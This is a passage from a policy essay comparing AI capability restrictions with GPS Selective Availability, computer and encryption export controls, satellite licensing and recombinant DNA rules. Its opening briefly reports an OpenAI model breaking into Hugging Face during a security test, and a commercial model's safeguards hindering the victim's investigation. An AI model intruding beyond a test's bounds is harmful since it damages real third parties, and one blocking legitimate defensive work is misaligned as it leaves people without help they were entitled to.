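The invented model also assumes that the restriction doesn't affect the defenses, but defenders use AI too. In July 2026 an OpenAI model undergoing a security test broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to the consultant Brian Williamson, writing for CEPA, a policy institute, Hugging Face turned to a commercial frontier model for help, but its safeguards got in the way. Hugging Face instead investigated the attack with GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. Williamson opposes most new AI regulation and this is a single incident, but it shows a safeguard hindering the victim of an attack.

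*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this problem mathematically. It assumes that sophisticated attackers and ordinary defenders each find a substitute for a withheld model at a random time. If a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year, the share still without one after *t* years is e^(−λt), and this is the share that gains from release. With Commey's illustrative rates of 0.95 for attackers and 0.70 for defenders, 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders would still have no substitute after one year, so withholding the model would hold back a larger share of defenders.

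This does not settle the case for release, because opportunistic attackers, who would never look for a substitute, would gain almost the full capability if the model became public. Commey compared policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Controlled access was the best policy in 2.5% of the combinations that put opportunistic misuse in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% of those that put it in the highest quarter. These percentages are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose. But they suggest that the spread of a capability among skilled attackers is a poor reason to lift a restriction that mainly stops unskilled ones.

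Commey's model also estimates the chance that a head start works, meaning that selected defenders deploy their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the AI model becomes public. At his baseline rates, defenders take about five months on average and attackers about a year, and a one-year head start succeeds about 70% of the time. If defenders need two years and attackers three months, the chance is 11%, and a longer head start barely raises it, while faster patching would raise it more.

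### GPS Selective Availability

The US military built the Global Positioning System (GPS) for its own use and deliberately made the public signal less accurate to stop enemies from using it to aim weapons precisely. This feature, called Selective Availability, took effect on 25 March 1990. According to the government's *GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points*, it altered the satellites' clock signals and orbital data to produce errors of about 100 meters, which military receivers could remove.

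By 1995, differential GPS was a good alternative. A ground station that knows its own position measures the error in the signal and broadcasts a correction. The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995) reported that commercial differential services came close to one-meter accuracy in most populated parts of the world. The Coast Guard and the Federal Aviation Administration were planning their own services, which would correct the error that another part of the US government was deliberately adding to the signal.

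The Defense Department replied that most enemies would use the public signal because it took less effort, and that American forces could jam or destroy the correction stations. The council's committee answered that anyone able to operate GPS-guided weapons could set up a small, hard-to-find station in less than an hour. They disagreed about the last term of the invented model, the share of attackers with an equal alternative. People who defend AI safeguards that experts can evade argue much as the Defense Department did, and the argument is stronger for AI because unskilled attackers are a large part of the worry.

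The committee recommended jamming signals where there was fighting instead of degrading them everywhere. The White House's *U.S. Global Positioning System Policy* (1996) announced that the government intended to end Selective Availability within a decade, after giving the military time to prepare. It also required the president to decide every year from 2000 whether to continue it. In the first review, Defense Secretary William Cohen found that Selective Availability had "minimal military utility", according to a memo in the Clinton Presidential Library. President Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, ended it from midnight on 1 May, citing a demonstrated ability to deny the signals region by region. The public signal became up to ten times more accurate.

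GPS fits the relaxation view well. Attackers had alternatives, a new defense was ready, and the harm from the restriction had grown with the number of users, which the White House fact sheet *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000) put at more than four million. The new defense was also a restriction, but a much narrower one. The equivalent for AI might be to screen orders for synthetic DNA more strictly and let models answer more biology questions. The government also had a commercial motive. The memo to Clinton expressed hope that a better free signal would discourage Europe from building its own system, Galileo, though Europe went on to build it.

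Lifting this restriction was also unusually safe, because the government controlled the satellites and could have degraded the signal again. An AI company can likewise tighten a classifier that it has loosened too far, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. Restrictions should therefore loosen sooner on models that companies host themselves.

### Restrictions that outlive their reasons

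One objection is that a restriction may survive long after it should have gone, since officials get more blame for a disaster than for a lost benefit. The end of Selective Availability partly supports this, as it came five years after the National Research Council found that the feature would soon be useless against enemies. Clinton also ordered the Defense Department to do nothing that would prevent its reactivation. The Air Force then planned the same feature for its next satellites, GPS III, and an advisory board objected that this made other countries distrust GPS, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ditch Selective Degradation* reports. The government did not decide to buy the satellites without it until September 2007, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Selective Availability Feature Eliminated from GPS III Satellites*.

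For seven years, then, the government kept the kind of emergency power that worries people who believe restrictions only ratchet tighter. The official history *Selective Availability* records that six days after the September 2001 attacks on New York and Washington, the board in charge of GPS announced that Selective Availability was still off and that the policy had not changed. The government did not use the power then and later gave it up.

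The 1996 policy probably helped, because it required someone to decide each year whether to continue. It probably also helped that the recommendation to stop came from the Defense Department, which would have taken much of the blame for a mistake and could offer jamming as a replacement. Few AI restrictions have such a review date, and for many of them nobody has yet identified the defense that would make them unnecessary.

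A harder problem for the relaxation view is that resilience takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, which Kapoor and Narayanan themselves think the U.S. federal government handles badly. The executive branch, by contrast, can restrict a few AI companies on its own. If they are right, defenses will improve slowly and many restrictions will stay because they are still needed. Meanwhile, rival and open-weight models will keep spreading, so some restrictions could end because they no longer stop anyone, before the defenses meant to replace them exist.

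## The case that restrictions move with the frontier

Once a capability has spread so far that restricting it stops nobody, companies and governments can instead restrict capabilities that have not spread yet. On the moving-boundary view, they restrict what only the best models can do and lift the restriction once ordinary models can do it too. Until then, they make exceptions for users whose identity they have checked, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's trusted access programs already do. The total amount of restriction may then stay about the same while the restricted capabilities change.

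Whether the number of restrictions grows depends on how fast models gain dangerous capabilities and how long each restriction lasts. Suppose models gain four dangerous capabilities a year and companies restrict each one for two years. After the first two years, eight capabilities are restricted at any time, though not the same eight. If companies never lifted a restriction, the number would reach 40 after ten years. If progress instead sped up to eight new capabilities a year and each restriction still lasted two years, the number would settle at 16, double the original eight, even though every restriction was temporary.

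### Two partial versions of the argument

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), the American policy researcher Dean Ball proposes that AI developers volunteer for oversight by government-authorized private bodies in return for protection from lawsuits over their users' misuse. He wants to focus on the frontier because new dangers will probably appear there first, when society is least prepared. Only a few firms work there, and watching them shows the government what many more people will soon have. Like Toner, he expects the cost of a given capability to fall quickly, to about a tenth within 12 months.

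Ball shares the worry that a fixed legal threshold would soon cover far more developers than it did at first, and adds that the smaller ones may be unable to comply. He would rather regulate the leading companies than particular models. That avoids an outdated threshold, but such a rule could cover everything those companies make, so it wouldn't necessarily free their older models from restrictions, and Ball doesn't predict that it would. He writes that the rules that follow the transition to advanced AI may be broader than today's proposals or much lighter.

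*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) adds exceptions based on who the user is. Regulators would sort AI systems into three tiers. Anyone could use the least capable systems anonymously and download their weights. Users of research and business systems would face registration and identity checks that become stricter as capability rises. Only vetted organizations could use the most capable systems.

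The paper describes its top tier as systems at or near the frontier, which would mean that a model drops to a lower tier as better ones appear. But Toh and Jain also want tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, to be the main factor separating the top two tiers. A model that can give such help today will still be able to in 2036, so it would stay in the top tier unless regulators changed the test.

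### Export limits on high-performance computers

Like the limits on encryption key length, US export limits on powerful computers rose repeatedly. The government restricted these machines because they can help design nuclear weapons and manage battles. It measured their performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From January 1996 it sorted countries into four tiers. Close allies could buy any machine, while Tier 4 countries, such as Iran and North Korea, could buy almost none.

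The table mostly shows the limits for Tier 3, a group of countries that included China, India and Russia, and exporters needed a license for anything faster. The first two rows are older and give the official definition of a supercomputer. The limits appear in a report for Congress by McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, and in the government's own rules.

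| Date | Civilian customers (MTOPS) | Military customers (MTOPS) | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 195 | Starting point |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 | Agreement with Japan, the other main maker |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 | 7,000 expected to be widely available within two years |
| August 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 (from January 2000) | Rapid progress; no way to control machines up to 6,500 |
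| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 (from August) | Rapid progress |
| October 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | Wide availability; buyers could easily upgrade smaller machines |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | Buyers could link personal computers into clusters |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | Wide availability |

The limit for civilian customers in Tier 3 rose 27-fold in six years, but the fastest machines always needed a license. By 2004 an ordinary new desktop ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many home computers would have needed a license under the 1996 limit.

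Officials justified the increases mainly by what buyers could get anyway. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) called machines of 6,500 MTOPS or less "uncontrollable". Officials had not decided that faster computers were harmless. The bureau's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) warned that machines of 10,000 MTOPS or more had a significant number of strategic uses, but its *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) let Tier 3 customers buy machines nearly three times as fast as that.

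*Export Controls* (2000), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, called the system ineffective because people had already linked uncontrolled machines into clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS, when the limit was 28,000. It also found that the president's reports to Congress did not explain how military uses of computers at the new limits would affect national security. GAO recommended that the Defense Department work out what countermeasures it needed. The department replied that it was already reviewing similar issues, but provided no documents when GAO asked for them. The following month, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) raised the limit to 85,000, citing clusters.

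This fits the moving boundary better than the relaxation view. The government lifted controls on older capabilities because it could no longer withhold them, and there is little sign that it had used the delay to prepare. The ratchet also partly explains what happened. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that in January 2001 President Clinton supported ending the computer controls, but that a 1997 law required him to keep them. In 2003, the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing that law's provisions.

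In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS itself. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), MTOPS counted simple operations that cheap chips performed for multimedia, and so overstated those chips' scientific computing power by up to a factor of two. It also did not distinguish clusters of ordinary processors from vector machines, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and mattered more for national security. The new measure counts only high-precision arithmetic, in trillions of operations per second, and weights it by type of processor.

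*Adjusted peak performance* = 0.9 × (speed of vector processors) + 0.3 × (speed of other processors)

Under the new limit of 0.75, a computer with ordinary processors could reach 2.5 trillion operations per second, but one with vector processors could reach only about 0.83 trillion. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose this limit partly because Chinese clusters already ranked among the world's 500 fastest computers. The limit now depended on whether a country could easily build that kind of machine itself, as well as on the machine's speed.

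AI thresholds based on training compute have a similar weakness. Toh and Jain note that the link between compute and capability changes as algorithms improve. Ball adds that many such thresholds would have missed the first reasoning models, which gained much of their ability from a later stage of training.

### Licenses for satellite imagery

Officials had to raise the computer limits each time, but US rules for private imaging satellites are designed to adjust as the market changes. NOAA licenses these satellites, and its 2020 rule, *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems*, ties a company's obligations to what others already sell.

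Tier 1 is for satellites whose data are substantially the same as data from foreign sources. They face few rules because, as The Space Review explains, restricting them would achieve little. Tier 2 is for satellites that only other American systems can match. Their operators must also accept "shutter control", which lets the government order them to limit imaging for a time. Tier 3 is for satellites whose data nobody else offers.

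Tier 3 licenses can carry extra conditions, which officials write with the applicant and which last one to three years. According to Ground Based Space Matters' *NOAA's Changes to its Remote Sensing Requirements* (2020), these conditions exist to give the government time to adapt its operations to the new technology. For example, an army might learn to hide equipment from a new sensor. The conditions work like Toner's adaptation buffer, but with a fixed time limit. The Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Releases New Regulations to Support U.S. Leadership* adds that the government must consider data that companies already sell or plan to sell, and may not impose more conditions once it has issued a license.

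SpaceNews reports that in August 2023 NOAA removed conditions that had applied to several companies' Tier 3 licenses for up to three years. According to Breaking Defense, the agency said the conditions had kept the companies from offering their full capabilities to the public. Some restrictions probably remain, since the Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2022) lists additional standard conditions for Tier 3 alongside the temporary ones.

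This is the clearest example of a restriction that moves with the frontier, but it may be an easy case. Much of the danger was to the government's own secrets, so the agencies that wanted a delay could also do the work of adapting. With AI, a government might impose the delay while thousands of hospitals and small firms had to adapt. The delay could also last too long. If open-weight models trail the best ones by about eight months, as Ee and Kraprayoon estimate, a three-year condition would, for most of its term, restrict something people could already download.

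### Late thresholds and lasting checks

A moving threshold works only if it is updated in time. In 1999, Jones pointed out in Tech Monitor that a Pentium III chip was rated at 1,300 MTOPS. Under the 1996 rules, an exporter could in theory need approval to send China a workstation with two of them. Congress had made updates slower with a 1997 law. It required exporters to notify the government before sending a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to Tier 3 countries, and the president could raise that threshold only six months after justifying the change to Congress. Congress later cut the wait to 60 days.

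Officials can also loosen limits too early. The 2002 rule (Federal Register, 2002) cited the "widespread availability of computers", and its limit matched a server with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors. GAO later found that only one of ten companies it surveyed had such a system, according to IT World Canada. A government that relies on industry forecasts may release technology nobody else has, though waiting for proof that a capability has spread means restricting ordinary products.

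Another objection is that identity checks are a lasting restriction on people who need anonymity and give the company a record of what everyone else asked. The computer rules give this objection some support. In 1994 the United States controlled computers of 6 MTOPS or more for Iran and Syria, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994). The regulations still contained an anti-terrorism threshold of 6 MTOPS in 2006, though that was about the power of Intel's 386 chip from 1985. Officials simply converted it to the new measure.

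But some checks based on identity ended. The government merged Tier 2 into Tier 1 in 2001 because it no longer saw a security threat from those countries. The 1994 rule also released earlier buyers from special license conditions once their machines no longer needed that kind of license. Identity checks seem to last as long as the government remains suspicious of the buyers or countries they cover.

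Vetting can also fail, which may lead to tighter rules for everyone. From 1996, exporters had to judge for themselves whether a Tier 3 customer was civilian. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) reports that in 1997 several of them shipped computers without licenses to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a military customer. Congress responded with the notification law, which covered civilian customers too. By January 2002 the government had a backlog of about 700 inspections of exported computers, including some computers no longer advanced enough to control.

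Finally, vetting may favor large organizations and the citizens of favored countries. Toh and Jain would open their top tier only to organizations, which would exclude even trustworthy independent researchers. The 2001 computer rule barred nationals of seven countries from using machines exported under it, even remotely, with a partial exception for some commercial buyers. On its face, the rule meant that an Iranian student at a German university could not log in to the university's new American supercomputer. Vetting individuals on their own record would be fairer, but it costs more per person, and a company could lose a lot by misjudging one applicant.

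### Telling the three views apart

The computer rules support different views depending on the customer. They loosened for a Belgian company, which needed a license for a supercomputer in 1994 but could buy any machine without one from 1996. The threshold kept moving for an Indian company but hardly moved for an Iranian one. An average would hide these differences, so data on AI restrictions need to separate anonymous users, verified individuals, approved organizations and foreigners.

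Each year, researchers could give the newest model available to each group of users a fixed set of sensitive but legitimate tasks, plus a new set at the edge of what models can do. Only the moving-boundary hypothesis predicts that companies will unblock the old tasks once several rivals' models can do them, yet keep blocking new ones at about the same rate. If companies unblock the old tasks only for verified users, the boundary has moved for those users and the ratchet has held for everyone else.

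The timing of each release would also help distinguish the two views. If the moving-boundary view is right, a company should loosen its restrictions soon after competitors catch up, whether or not defenders are ready. If the relaxation view is right, it should also loosen them when a defense arrives, even if it is still the only company with the capability.

These tests have to use new models, because an old model with few restrictions is weaker evidence than it seems. An exported computer keeps working for years after its maker stops selling it, but an AI company can retire a model it hosts, and users then depend on whether the replacement will still do the same task.

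## Cryptography: whether controls end once the technology is available abroad

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The United States restricted its export for decades and lifted most of the limits in January 2000. By then foreign companies had been selling encryption for years, so the case is a good test of whether controls end once a technology is available abroad. Enough time has also passed to see the controls' lasting effects.

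### Key length

The main limits were on the length of the key, a string of bits (ones and zeros). An attacker without the key can try every possible string until one works, and each added bit doubles the number of possibilities. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A 56-bit key has 16 more bits, so the search takes 2^16, or 65,536, times as much work.

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, showed that the 56-bit keys of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government had adopted in 1977, were no longer secure. EFF's machine cost less than $250,000 and tried 88 billion keys a second. It found the key to a test message in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of the possible keys. Six months later the machine and nearly 100,000 personal computers broke another DES message in 22 hours and 15 minutes, as EFF (1999) reported.

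| Key length | Possible keys | Time for the 1998 machine to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 9.5 days |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 6.6 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | About 10^20 years |

Two and a half years earlier, Washington Technology's *Lotus Breaks Cryptography Coalition* (1996) had quoted Stephen Walker, president of the security company Trusted Information Systems, who thought a 64-bit key would take thousands of years to break. A fixed limit on key length therefore gets stricter in effect, because the products it allows protect their users less every year.

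### From munition to retail product

The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes two purposes of the controls. The government wanted to slow the spread of strong encryption because it makes foreign messages harder for intelligence agencies to read. It also wanted companies to ask permission so it could monitor and influence what they built. The law classed encryption as a munition, and until 1983 every export needed its own State Department license. According to Reason's *Code Words* (1992), the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had so much influence over these decisions that it stopped exports of antivirus software.

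In July 1992 the NSA agreed with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, to let companies easily export mass-market software with 40-bit keys if it used one of two approved algorithms. Critics quoted in Garfinkel's *NSA allows encryption* objected that such short keys would give users a false sense of security.

Americans could use encryption of any strength within the United States, which worried the police. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (April 1993) announced the Clipper chip, a voluntary device for scrambling telephone calls. Each chip's two keys would be kept in separate databases, and officials with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both. This arrangement is called key escrow, and officials later promoted a broader version as "key recovery". The administration left open whether it would restrict stronger encryption if the plan failed. Few people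 bought the chip, and the government never banned stronger products for domestic use.

Lotus, a software company, made a similar bargain. It got permission to sell software with 64-bit encryption abroad by giving the US government 24 bits of the key. The NSA then had to guess only the remaining 40 bits, while a foreign spy had to guess all 64.

The table shows how the limits rose. It draws on the council's history, the White House's *Administration Updates Encryption Policy* (1998), and the Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) and *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000). The bureau issued a later rule with the same title as the last of these in October 2000.

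| Date | What companies could export widely | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Before July 1992 | Very little; officials judged each product | Usually a State Department license |
| July 1992 | 40-bit mass-market software | Approved algorithms; public keys of at most 512 bits |
| December 1996 | 56-bit products, for two years | Review, and a commitment to build key recovery |
| December 1998 | 56-bit products; any strength for certain industries in about 45 countries | One-time review |
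| January 2000 | Any strength for non-government users; retail products for everyone | Review, with a 30-day wait |
| October 2000 | Any strength for all users in the EU and eight other countries | No 30-day wait |

Trusted customers got strong encryption first. Banks could already buy it in the early 1990s, and the 1998 policy added insurers, health organizations, online merchants and the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. About a year later, the government allowed sales to nearly everyone else.

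Even a restriction on harmless behavior could take years to remove. Americans who took encryption software abroad for their own use needed a temporary export license, although the National Research Council says that taking it was widely recognized as harmless. The administration promised in February 1994 to drop the requirement but took two years to do so, which its own senior officials agreed was far too long.

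### Why the controls ended

A controlled item meets the foreign availability test if buyers can get it from sources outside the controlling country. In October 1993, Walker's company presented evidence to Congress that encryption met this test. By March 1996, its survey had found 1,181 encryption products worldwide, including American ones.

The count overstates what foreign buyers could get. The National Research Council looked at brochures and manuals for foreign products and found that many of the products were badly designed. One British product let users choose a one-character key. Walker's company had obtained copies of fewer than a tenth of the products whose brochures it held. A government study in January 1996 found no foreign general-purpose software, such as word processors, with built-in encryption. The council concluded that the controls had slowed the spread of encryption, since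 most people use it only if it comes with a program they already want. The controls did little against major powers, which made their own encryption.

On 15 November 1996 President Clinton ordered commercial encryption moved from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods, and the department's rule followed on 30 December (GAO, *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List*). The law required officials to consider foreign availability when they licensed dual-use goods, so the move should have given it more weight. To avoid a situation in which foreign availability might force it to end the controls, the administration specified in the White House's *Executive Order 13026* (1996) that the department did not have to issue a license or lift a control on those grounds.

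American companies complained about lost sales, though nobody could measure them well. One trade group cited known losses of $160 million in 1993, while another said $6 billion to $9 billion in revenue was at risk. The council couldn't estimate the size of the affected market even to within a factor of 100.

The controls also weakened security inside the United States. Netscape sold Americans a boxed version of its web browser with strong encryption, but far more of them used the free download, which had 40-bit keys because foreigners could download it too. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* (1998), the administration used export controls to influence what people could buy at home, since most companies didn't want to make two versions.

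As people began to shop and bank online, weak encryption became a problem for many more businesses. The White House listed electronic commerce first among the interests behind the 1998 changes, and the exemptions went largely to industries that needed it. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* describes how industry and privacy groups lobbied Congress to loosen the rules, so the White House was not just presenting a retreat as support for business. Five House committees worked on a bill to loosen the rules in 1999, which the administration opposed. That September, the White House gave up most of the limits itself in *Administration Announces New Approach to Encryption* (1999). It may have preferred a rule it could write and later amend on its own to a law passed by Congress.

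The courts added pressure late. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 for the right to publish the source code of an encryption program. In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* that requiring a license to publish such code violated the First Amendment. The court withdrew that decision in September to rehear the case, but before it did, a new rule in January 2000 let people post source code online if they notified the government. The litigation probably helped bring about that change, but it can't explain why the administration had loosened the limits on commercial products in 1998, well before the appeals court ruled.

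The intelligence agencies may have resisted less because they had other ways to read messages, such as exploiting badly designed products. Senior officials also already accepted that interception would get harder in the long run. In 2013 newspapers reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had spent heavily since 2000 on getting around encryption, partly by weakening standards and working with companies. Most of this spending came after the controls had ended, so it seems more like a result of losing them than a reason for giving them up.

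Foreign encryption products and industry complaints both existed by 1993, more than six years before the government lifted most limits, so neither alone can explain the timing. The main change in the late 1990s was the growth of electronic commerce, which gave many influential businesses a reason to want strong encryption. EFF's machine then made it very hard to argue that 56-bit keys were enough for them. Foreign availability weakened the case for the controls but was not enough on its own to end them.

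### What the controls left behind

The January 2000 rule kept some requirements, including the review and the 30-day wait. Twenty-five years later, a small residue of the controls remained, as exporters of some products still had to send officials an annual report.

The export limits had a more dangerous lasting effect on old software. In 1992 the State Department limited easily exportable software to 512-bit public keys, which browsers and websites use to agree on a secret key. Public keys need to be longer than the keys in the table above because an attacker can solve a mathematical problem instead of trying every value. Developers built weak "export" settings into web software to meet the limit, and many left them there after 2000.

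In March 2015 researchers disclosed FREAK, a flaw that let an attacker exploit these settings. An attacker who controlled the connection between a browser and a website could alter the browser's request to ask for export encryption. If the site still supported it, the site sent a 512-bit key, which some browsers accepted because of a bug. The attacker could factor that key in hours on rented computers and then read the traffic. Two months later, researchers disclosed Logjam, which used a similar trick against another method of agreeing on keys. About 8% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable to Logjam at first. No law had required export encryption for fifteen years, so the harm came from a restriction that had already ended.

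Governments have also kept asking for access to encrypted data. Apple's Advanced Data Protection keeps the keys to most of a user's cloud data on the user's devices, so Apple can't read the data even if a court orders it to. Under a 2016 law, the British government gave Apple a secret notice requiring it to keep the ability to help investigators. Apple withdrew the feature from British users in February 2025. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, reports that a tribunal confirmed the notice's existence on 19 November 2026, after officials had refused to do so for almost two years. In the first half of 2027, the tribunal will consider whether the notice is lawful.

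According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), the government reportedly withdrew one notice and issued a narrower one that covered only the UK. Apple still offers the feature in other countries. Liberty (2026), a British civil liberties group, reported in August that Apple had filed a second complaint against the government's powers.

The European Union has been more cautious. In June 2026, governments moved to revive a lapsed temporary law that had let messaging services voluntarily scan for child sexual abuse material (Euronews, *EU countries consider risky move to revive message-scanning regime*, 2026). In July, Parliament voted to exclude end-to-end encrypted chats, which only the sender and recipient can read (Euronews, *EU Parliament excludes end-to-end chats from message-scanning regime*, 2026). The final version extends voluntary scanning until 2028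 and exempts encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal (Euronews, *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028*, 2026).

These demands arose separately from the American export rules. Britain passed a new law, and neither Britain nor the EU is trying to bring back short keys. The demands do resemble the Clipper chip, since the dispute is again about whether anyone besides the user should be able to unlock the data. The limit on key length ended and has not returned, which supports the relaxation view. But governments still wanted access to encrypted data, and they imposed new restrictions once they found another way to pursue it. Similarly, even if particular AI restrictions end, governments will probably impose new ones for the same purpose.

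### How far the case carries over to AI

Open-weight models resemble the encryption software of the 1990s. The National Research Council pointed out that people can copy software perfectly at almost no cost, so a single copy taken abroad can supply everyone there. The same is true of model weights. Both technologies are also dual-use, and many legitimate businesses want them.

The US government could slow the spread of encryption even when good programs were free online, because many of the people it wanted to monitor used whatever software came with their computers. AI restrictions target people trying to do harm, and the more determined of them will put up with a model that is inconvenient to download and use. An open-weight model with a dangerous capability should therefore undermine restrictions on skilled attackers sooner than free encryption undermined export controls. Opportunists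 are more likely to use whatever is convenient, as many computer users did in the 1990s, so a safeguard on the most convenient product may keep working against them for years.

The strongest AI models are harder to copy than encryption software. Any competent programmer could write an encryption program from published descriptions, but frontier models run on a few companies' servers and are very expensive to train. Each new capability is therefore scarce for a while, even if open-weight developers catch up within months.

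There was also a practical limit to how strong encryption needed to be. Nobody can search all the values of a 128-bit key, so for most purposes a longer key adds nothing. Once the government had allowed 128 bits, there was no stronger product left to restrict. Export limits on computers kept moving instead of ending, because computers kept getting faster. AI models resemble computers in this respect, because each generation can bring new dangers. The newest models could therefore remain restricted even if every existing capability became unrestricted, as encryption did.

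AI and encryption also differ in the harm they can cause. Strong encryption protects its users, and the government mostly loses intelligence that the public never hears about. An AI model that helped someone make a pathogen could contribute to a visible catastrophe, and officials who had lifted the restriction would get the blame. Demand is also lower, since almost every business needs encryption but few need detailed answers about dangerous viruses. AI help with finding software flaws is more like encryption because nearly every company with a network benefits from it, although attackers can use it directly in a way that they can't use encryption.

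AI companies can also restrict some customers with little effect on the rest. Software companies in the 1990s didn't want to make two versions of a product, so export limits also weakened the encryption sold to Americans, and Americans complained. Anthropic already sells one model with two sets of safeguards, and Apple removed a feature in one country while keeping it everywhere else. If banks and large software companies can get a less restricted model through trusted access, they have less reason to lobby for looser restrictions on everyone else. Exempting banks didn't keep the encryption controls in place, largely because software companies wanted to sell to the mass market. AI companies want that market too, and they can loosen most of their own safeguards without waiting for Congress.

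A company that hosts a model can also see what its customers ask, which is roughly the access the government wanted from the Clipper chip. The company can therefore allow a risky use and still catch some of the people who abuse it. This is a reason to expect looser rules on hosted models for customers who give up some privacy, and it makes anonymous access less likely to return.

The encryption case is a good guide to AI capabilities that many businesses need and that people can already download. It suggests that restrictions on these capabilities will mostly end, though perhaps years after the restrictions stop working against skilled attackers. The comparison is weak for AI assistance with biological weapons, where there are few paying customers to push for change, and for capabilities that only the newest models have.

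## Biology: whether evidence of safety lifts a moratorium

Biologists have twice paused some of their own experiments for fear of causing an epidemic. In 1974 they paused some work on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. In 1981 the US government exempted most of this work from its special rules. In 2012 biologists paused some gain-of-function research, which alters a pathogen in ways that may make it more dangerous. That pause ended after a year, but the government later restricted this research again, and in July 2026 it banned federal funding for the research it considers most dangerous. Because people feared mass death in both cases, they resemble restrictions on AI help with pathogens more closely than encryption does.

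### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974, a committee led by Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until the dangers were better understood. *Trust in Science* lists two types: those that could give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and those that used DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer. Nobody had been harmed, but according to Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, the fear was that an accidental change might make a harmless organism highly infectious.

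The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, some 150 people met at the Asilomar conference center in California and recommended that most of the experiments go ahead with containment, meaning barriers that keep an organism from escaping or from surviving if it does. They agreed that the barriers should match the estimated risk as closely as possible, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*. In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, issued guidelines for the scientists it supported, leaving biologists with more rules than before the pause. The NIH Guidelines prohibited some experiments and set a level of containment for each of the others. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*.

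Donald Fredrickson, who ran NIH at the time, thought the Guidelines needed revision within six months, but he recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that they stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years. NIH had not included a procedure for changing them, and federal law required a statement of their environmental impact. Opponents also sued. In May 1977, they filed a lawsuit to block an NIH study of the risks, which could have prevented the collection of evidence needed to settle the argument. NIH won that case in March 1978.

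Infection experts already had some of the evidence that loosened the rules. Fredrickson admits that the molecular biologists who wrote the Guidelines should have consulted these experts, who knew how unlikely *E. coli* K-12, the bacterium in most of the experiments, was to become an epidemic pathogen. In June 1977, experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. In the study that opponents had tried to block, mice that swallowed bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus did not become infected. By 1983, thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant organisms without any demonstrated hazard, according to *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983).

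The table, based on Johnson's and Talbot's histories, shows how the rules changed.

| Date | Main changes to the NIH Guidelines |
|---|---|
| June 1976 | Some experiments prohibited; containment required for the rest |
| December 1978 | Less containment in general; experiments with the lowest potential hazard exempt; a procedure for further changes |
| January 1980 | Less containment for some K-12 experiments; many K-12 researchers need to notify only a local committee |
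| November 1980 | Less containment for work with other organisms; simpler notification |
| July 1981 | K-12 and a few other organisms exempt |
| April 1982 | Rules simplified but still mandatory for institutions with NIH funding |

About 80% of recombinant DNA studies used E. coli K-12, so the 1981 exemption from NIH's rules covered roughly that share of the work. The actual share was probably a little lower, because a later version of the rules still excluded some K-12 experiments from the exemption, including those that needed special approval.

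NIH published its first full plan for risk experiments in September 1979, nine months after the 1978 revision of its Guidelines, the first big relaxation. The revision therefore relied more on expert judgment and existing knowledge of infection than on new experiments. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, a history of Europe's part in the debate, notes that the new Guidelines also suggested moving the burden of proof to people who wanted special precautions.

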